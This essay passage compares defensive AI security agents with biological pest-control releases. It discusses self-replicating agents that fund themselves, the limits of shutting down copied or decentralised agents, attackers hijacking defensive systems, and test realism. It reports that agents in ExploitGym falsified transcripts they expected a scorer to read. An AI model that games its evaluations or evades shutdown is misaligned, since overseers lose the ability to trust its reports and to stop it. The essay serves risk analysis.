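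AI agents already create other agents in a limited way. The ones that analysed the Hugging Face attack often started many more to share the work. The new agents ran on credits from OpenAI, so they depended on somebody continuing to pay. Operators can rely on this limit as long as an agent has no other source of money or computing power.

The vedalia beetle could not survive without its target pest, but the mongoose could live without rats. A defensive AI system falls between the two, because its budget doesn't shrink automatically when the threat does, but somebody can cut it. An AI agent that earned its own money would be closer to the mongoose. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes people's attempts to have AI agents support themselves through prediction markets and freelance work. Many of these attempts failed, but some succeeded.

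Apparent competition suggests another risk, although this is speculative. A cyber threat attracts money for defence, much as a pest feeds its control agent. If the defence is only partly effective, the threat persists, and so do the spending and its side effects. In the ecological model, harm to native species was worst when the control agent was partly effective. The model's numbers do not carry over to cyber defence, however, because companies can choose to cut spending in a way that insects cannot choose to limit their reproduction.

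### Recall and subversion

The biggest difference between the two fields is that AI systems are easier to change or stop than biocontrol agents. An operator can update an AI system, restrict it or switch it off, whereas Japan needed about 25 years to remove the mongoose from one island. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of it, according to a company statement that METR quotes.

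Recalling a defensive AI system does not undo what it has already done. CrowdStrike quickly withdrew its faulty update, but this did not restart the computers that had already crashed. Switching off the system may also leave whatever it was protecting open to attack.

A system is also much harder to recall once other people have copied it. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to publish their systems as open-source software, which lets hospitals and volunteers use them, but neither DARPA nor the teams can take back every copy. For self-copying AI agents, *Personality Self-Replicators* considers several ways to force a shutdown, including asking hosting companies to close the servers, model providers to refuse service and financial companies to block payments. These all work best against agents that use ordinary commercial services. An agent that ran an openly available model on a network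 with no central operator would be very difficult to stop.

An attacker can also take control of a defensive AI system, which nobody could do with the wolfsnail or the cane toad. The attacker then gets whatever access the owner has given the system. The owner probably trusts it more than other software and may have given it passwords or permission to change code. A biocontrol agent does harm by following its own biology, which a regulator can study in advance. But an attacker can look for the one situation in which a defensive AI system fails and create it on purpose, so a low rate of accidental harm is little evidence that the system is safe from attack.

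### Realism of testing

DARPA's contest was fairly realistic because it used real software, although its organisers chose most of the flaws. *SoK* (2026), a scholarly review of the contest, finds technical advances but also limitations that researchers have not yet overcome.

Results in the field can be worse. Garrity compared the ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude put 91.5 percent of them in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3 percent there. He also cites Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of the five flaws Mythos Preview had reported in it, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real security flaw. Maintainers know how people use their software, so they can often see that an attacker could never reach a particular piece of code. Similarly,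 someone who tests a wasp in a cage has difficulty judging whether it would ever meet a native caterpillar outdoors.

Counting the flaws that a system finds is also rather like testing whether the wolfsnail would eat the giant African snail, because it measures only the intended effect. The AI Now Institute's demonstration was closer to a host-range test, since it checked whether a defensive task could harm the user. A fuller test would add misleading evidence, which might have exposed the bias in METR's analysis, and check whether the patches broke anything else.

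An AI agent is harder to test than a quarantined beetle in one respect, because it may try to pass. The AI agents in ExploitGym believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, so they worked on ways to falsify them. METR estimates that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained falsified entries, though all the cases it found were small and obvious. But testers can also run the same software test thousands of times on a copy of a real network and delete everything afterwards, which would be impossible with an island.

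### Choosing between the two records

Biological control's two safety records are relevant to different defensive AI systems. The low rate of harm among established weed-control agents, 1 to 3 percent, is most relevant to narrow filters and to systems that propose patches for maintainers to check and test. These systems should rarely cause serious direct harm. They can still have indirect effects, as the knapweed gall flies did when they became food for mice. For example, an AI system that finds thousands of real flaws may never break anything itself, but maintainers can break things when they rush to repair those flaws.

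An AI agent that has wide access, reads material from strangers and approves its own commands is more like the wolfsnail and the mongoose than like a specialised insect. If it could also copy itself and fund its own operation, it would share most of the features that made those animals so destructive, and the good record of specialised insects would be no reason to think it safe.

The percentages should not be applied to AI. They come from catalogues of releases, and no comparable catalogue records how many defensive AI systems people have deployed and how many have caused harm. The METR and AI Now Institute failures come from one investigation and one demonstration, which are too few to calculate a rate from. Models also change much faster than insects. A weevil released in 1969 is still much the same animal, but a company may replace the model in a defensive AI system within months, and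 test results for the old model may not hold for the new one.

Refusing to use defensive AI also does harm, just as refusing to release the wasp that saved Hawaii's wiliwili trees would have. Attackers will keep using AI to look for flaws whether or not defenders do. If Mozilla had followed the AI Now Institute's advice in its broadest form, many of the bugs it fixed in April 2026 might still be in Firefox.
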